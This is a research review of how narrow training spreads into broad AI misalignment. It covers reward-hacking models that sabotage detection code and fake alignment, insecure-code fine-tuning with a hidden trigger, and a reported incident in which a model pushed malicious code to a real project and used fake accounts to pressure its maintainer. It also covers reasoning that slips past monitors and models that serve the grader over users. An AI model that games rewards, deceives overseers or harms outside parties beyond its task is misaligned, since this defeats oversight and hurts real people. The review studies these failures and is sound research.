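In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) report a failure of this kind at Anthropic. They further trained a pretrained model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tests. They then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

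It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with fictional attackers, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

The model then received ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts and rewards based on human preferences. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

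Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the cheating, for example by penalising it during training. The second was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered situations closer to agentic work. The third, inoculation prompting, changed the instructions during reinforcement learning to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

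Inoculation is the most informative of the three because it leaves the rewarded actions almost unchanged but changes whether they break a rule. This suggests that the broader misalignment came from learning to be the kind of model that breaks rules, not from the tricks themselves.

The experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where the tricks would work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation still led to undesirable generalisation.

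### Narrow training with broad effects

Earlier in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a similar effect without reinforcement learning in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

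In one control, the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. As with inoculation, the context changed what the behaviour implied about the assistant. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. The misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

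Later work traced the effect to features that many tasks share. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence was one they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to a model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced the misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model and used it to remove most of the misalignment from others trained on different harmful data.

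These experiments explain how training on a narrow task can affect behaviour on other tasks, but not why training changes the shared feature when a narrower change would also fit the data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues offer an answer in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. To train a model to give bad advice in only one field, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour in other fields. A general change to the model fitted the data better than a narrow change of the same size.

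A small calculation illustrates this preference. Suppose fitting the data requires raising a score by 5. Each unit of change in a shared feature raises the score by 2, and each unit in a narrow feature raises it by 1. The smallest combined change, measured by the sum of squares, is 2 units of the shared feature and 1 of the narrow one. The shared feature then supplies 4 of the 5 points, and changing it affects every other task that uses it.

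This calculation is the same for good and bad traits. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model, even when the examples came from a different field. A shared feature therefore makes both harm and repair spread easily, but it is no reason to expect the model to end up with the better trait.

### Judgement and action in a security incident

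The clearest evidence of a gap between judgement and action comes from a July 2026 incident in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity challenge. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

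According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left the challenge with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, it failed because it was mistaken about the facts, and better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at AISI. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives when its context fills up. They first removed wording that misleadingly called people simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as statements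 that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version, they either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the information had changed its answers but not its conduct. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as 86%, but that would still leave a very large gap between what the model said and what it did.

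When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The model was evidently able to stop, and a direct prohibition affected its behaviour far more than the fact that someone would be harmed. This difference matters because nobody can list every harmful action in advance. According to Cyber Daily, it had not previously been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

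Other models had the same problem. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never did. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

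### Overriding a judgement or never making one

The question may also prompt a judgement the model would not otherwise make. Only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm, so in many runs the model may never have considered the harm. Similarly, the language models in the earlier probe experiments might have worked out that a prompt was harmful only when asked.

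Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The model sometimes took reckless actions to serve a user's goals, and its activations indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. This is evidence that the model represented a norm but did not follow it, although it comes from different tasks.

The other is the pattern of errors in the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one too. They observed no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

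Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a task continue. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lack information about the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes this and other incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with a failure of operational security. Anthropic described the fake accounts as "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

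This kind of reasoning also weakens monitoring, because a plan against a simulated target appears acceptable to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

### Refraining for different reasons

AISI then built 100 simulated challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model attempted the final stage of an attack on someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

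| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. A model that stops because an attack looks too difficult may go ahead if the attack becomes easier, and a more capable successor may go ahead with the original attack.

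The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

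Test awareness would have to be very common to fully explain Mythos 5.1's low attack rate, which corresponds to one attack in 300 runs. If the model had recognised the test in 270 of those runs and behaved well only for that reason, its rate in the other 30 would be about 3%, still far below 60%. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the written reasoning can't establish how many runs were unaffected.

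The results for GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate how often it would attack in a real environment, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating attacks in such runs as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes failures other than hacking, in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

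### Following the grader

A model trained with an automatic grader can learn either to do what its users want or to do what the grader rewards. As in the earlier example of an AI that judges code, training can't distinguish between these while both produce the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader's preferences determine its behaviour.

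To test whether a model writes code to suit the grader or users, researchers change its beliefs about what each prefers. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and company memos, which say that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the code follows the grader's preference in both copies, the model writes code to suit the grader.

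The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

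The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the preferences changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

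| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test under those conditions would have ranked the two versions in the wrong order for any setting where the grader's preferences were different or unknown.

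Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The results cover mainly coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. Reinforcement learning may not generally produce it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project on one model, but it is a reason not to treat o3 as typical.

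### Why variety can select the wrong strategy

More varied training might seem to solve the problem, but seeking reward works in every environment, like the shortcuts that survive invariance training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

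A much simpler model than theirs makes the prediction plausible. Suppose 12 rounds of training are divided equally among k environments. Each environment has a local skill that earns reward only there. A general strategy earns reward everywhere but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each local skill. Each round doubles the weight of every skill or strategy that earned reward in that round.

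The general strategy doubles 12 times and each local skill doubles 12/k times. In any one environment, the ratio of the general strategy's weight to the local skill's is therefore

2^(12 − 12/k) / 1000.

| Number of environments | Doublings of each local skill | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | 34% |
| 6 | 2 | 51% |
| 12 | 1 | 67% |

The amount of training is the same in every row. Variety favours the general strategy because each local skill gets less practice. If the general strategy had started at a hundredth of the weight, three environments would have been enough for it to dominate. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same kind of trade-off, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start.

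Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from the grader's mistakes. Suppose both strategies start with equal weight, and in 3 of the 12 rounds the grader rewards something the user would not want. The weight of the reward-seeking strategy doubles 12 times and that of the well-intentioned one only 9 times, so reward-seeking ends up with eight times the weight. If the grader makes no mistakes, the weights stay equal.

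Adding more varied environments therefore has two effects. It helps a model learn features that a new task may need, as in the theory of task diversity. It also selects for general strategies, and a well-intentioned model scores as well as a reward-seeking one only if the grading is accurate. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, varied safety training worked because it rewarded good behaviour in situations that chat training had not covered.

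### Training on principles and reasons

Safe behaviour sometimes carries over to very different tasks. One promising way to encourage this is to train a model on the reasons for a rule as well as on examples of following it. A reason such as "this would harm someone who has not agreed to it" applies to both a conversation and a sequence of tool actions, while a rule such as "refuse requests that look like this" may apply only to the conversation.

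In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering. The models became better at refusing harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The improvement extended to requests in other languages and in encoded text, which the safety training had not included.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to agentic work in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught o3 a set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from a user. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is strong evidence that a trained norm can guide behaviour on new tasks. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was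 being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness caused part of the reduction.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) more directly compared training on examples alone with training on examples that include reasons. In the tests, a model acting as an agent could misbehave to achieve a goal. Training on good responses to similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on the same responses, rewritten to include reasoning about the model's values, reduced it to 3%. The training situations were alike in both cases, so the difference is hard to attribute to better coverage.

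Anthropic also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice but takes no actions. This improved behaviour in the agentic tests about as much as the earlier training did, with far less data. So chat training can carry over to agentic work, and its content seems to matter as well as its format.

Tests by an outside body give some further support. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for research sabotage by four frontier models and confirmed no cases. But some of the models often refused the tasks, and a refusal is little evidence of how a model would behave if it did the work.

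A model trained on reasons could also learn to give reasons because the grader rewards them. Højmark and colleagues point out that Schoen and colleagues' anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. In the AISI experiments, the reasons Mythos 5 gave supported whatever it was already doing.
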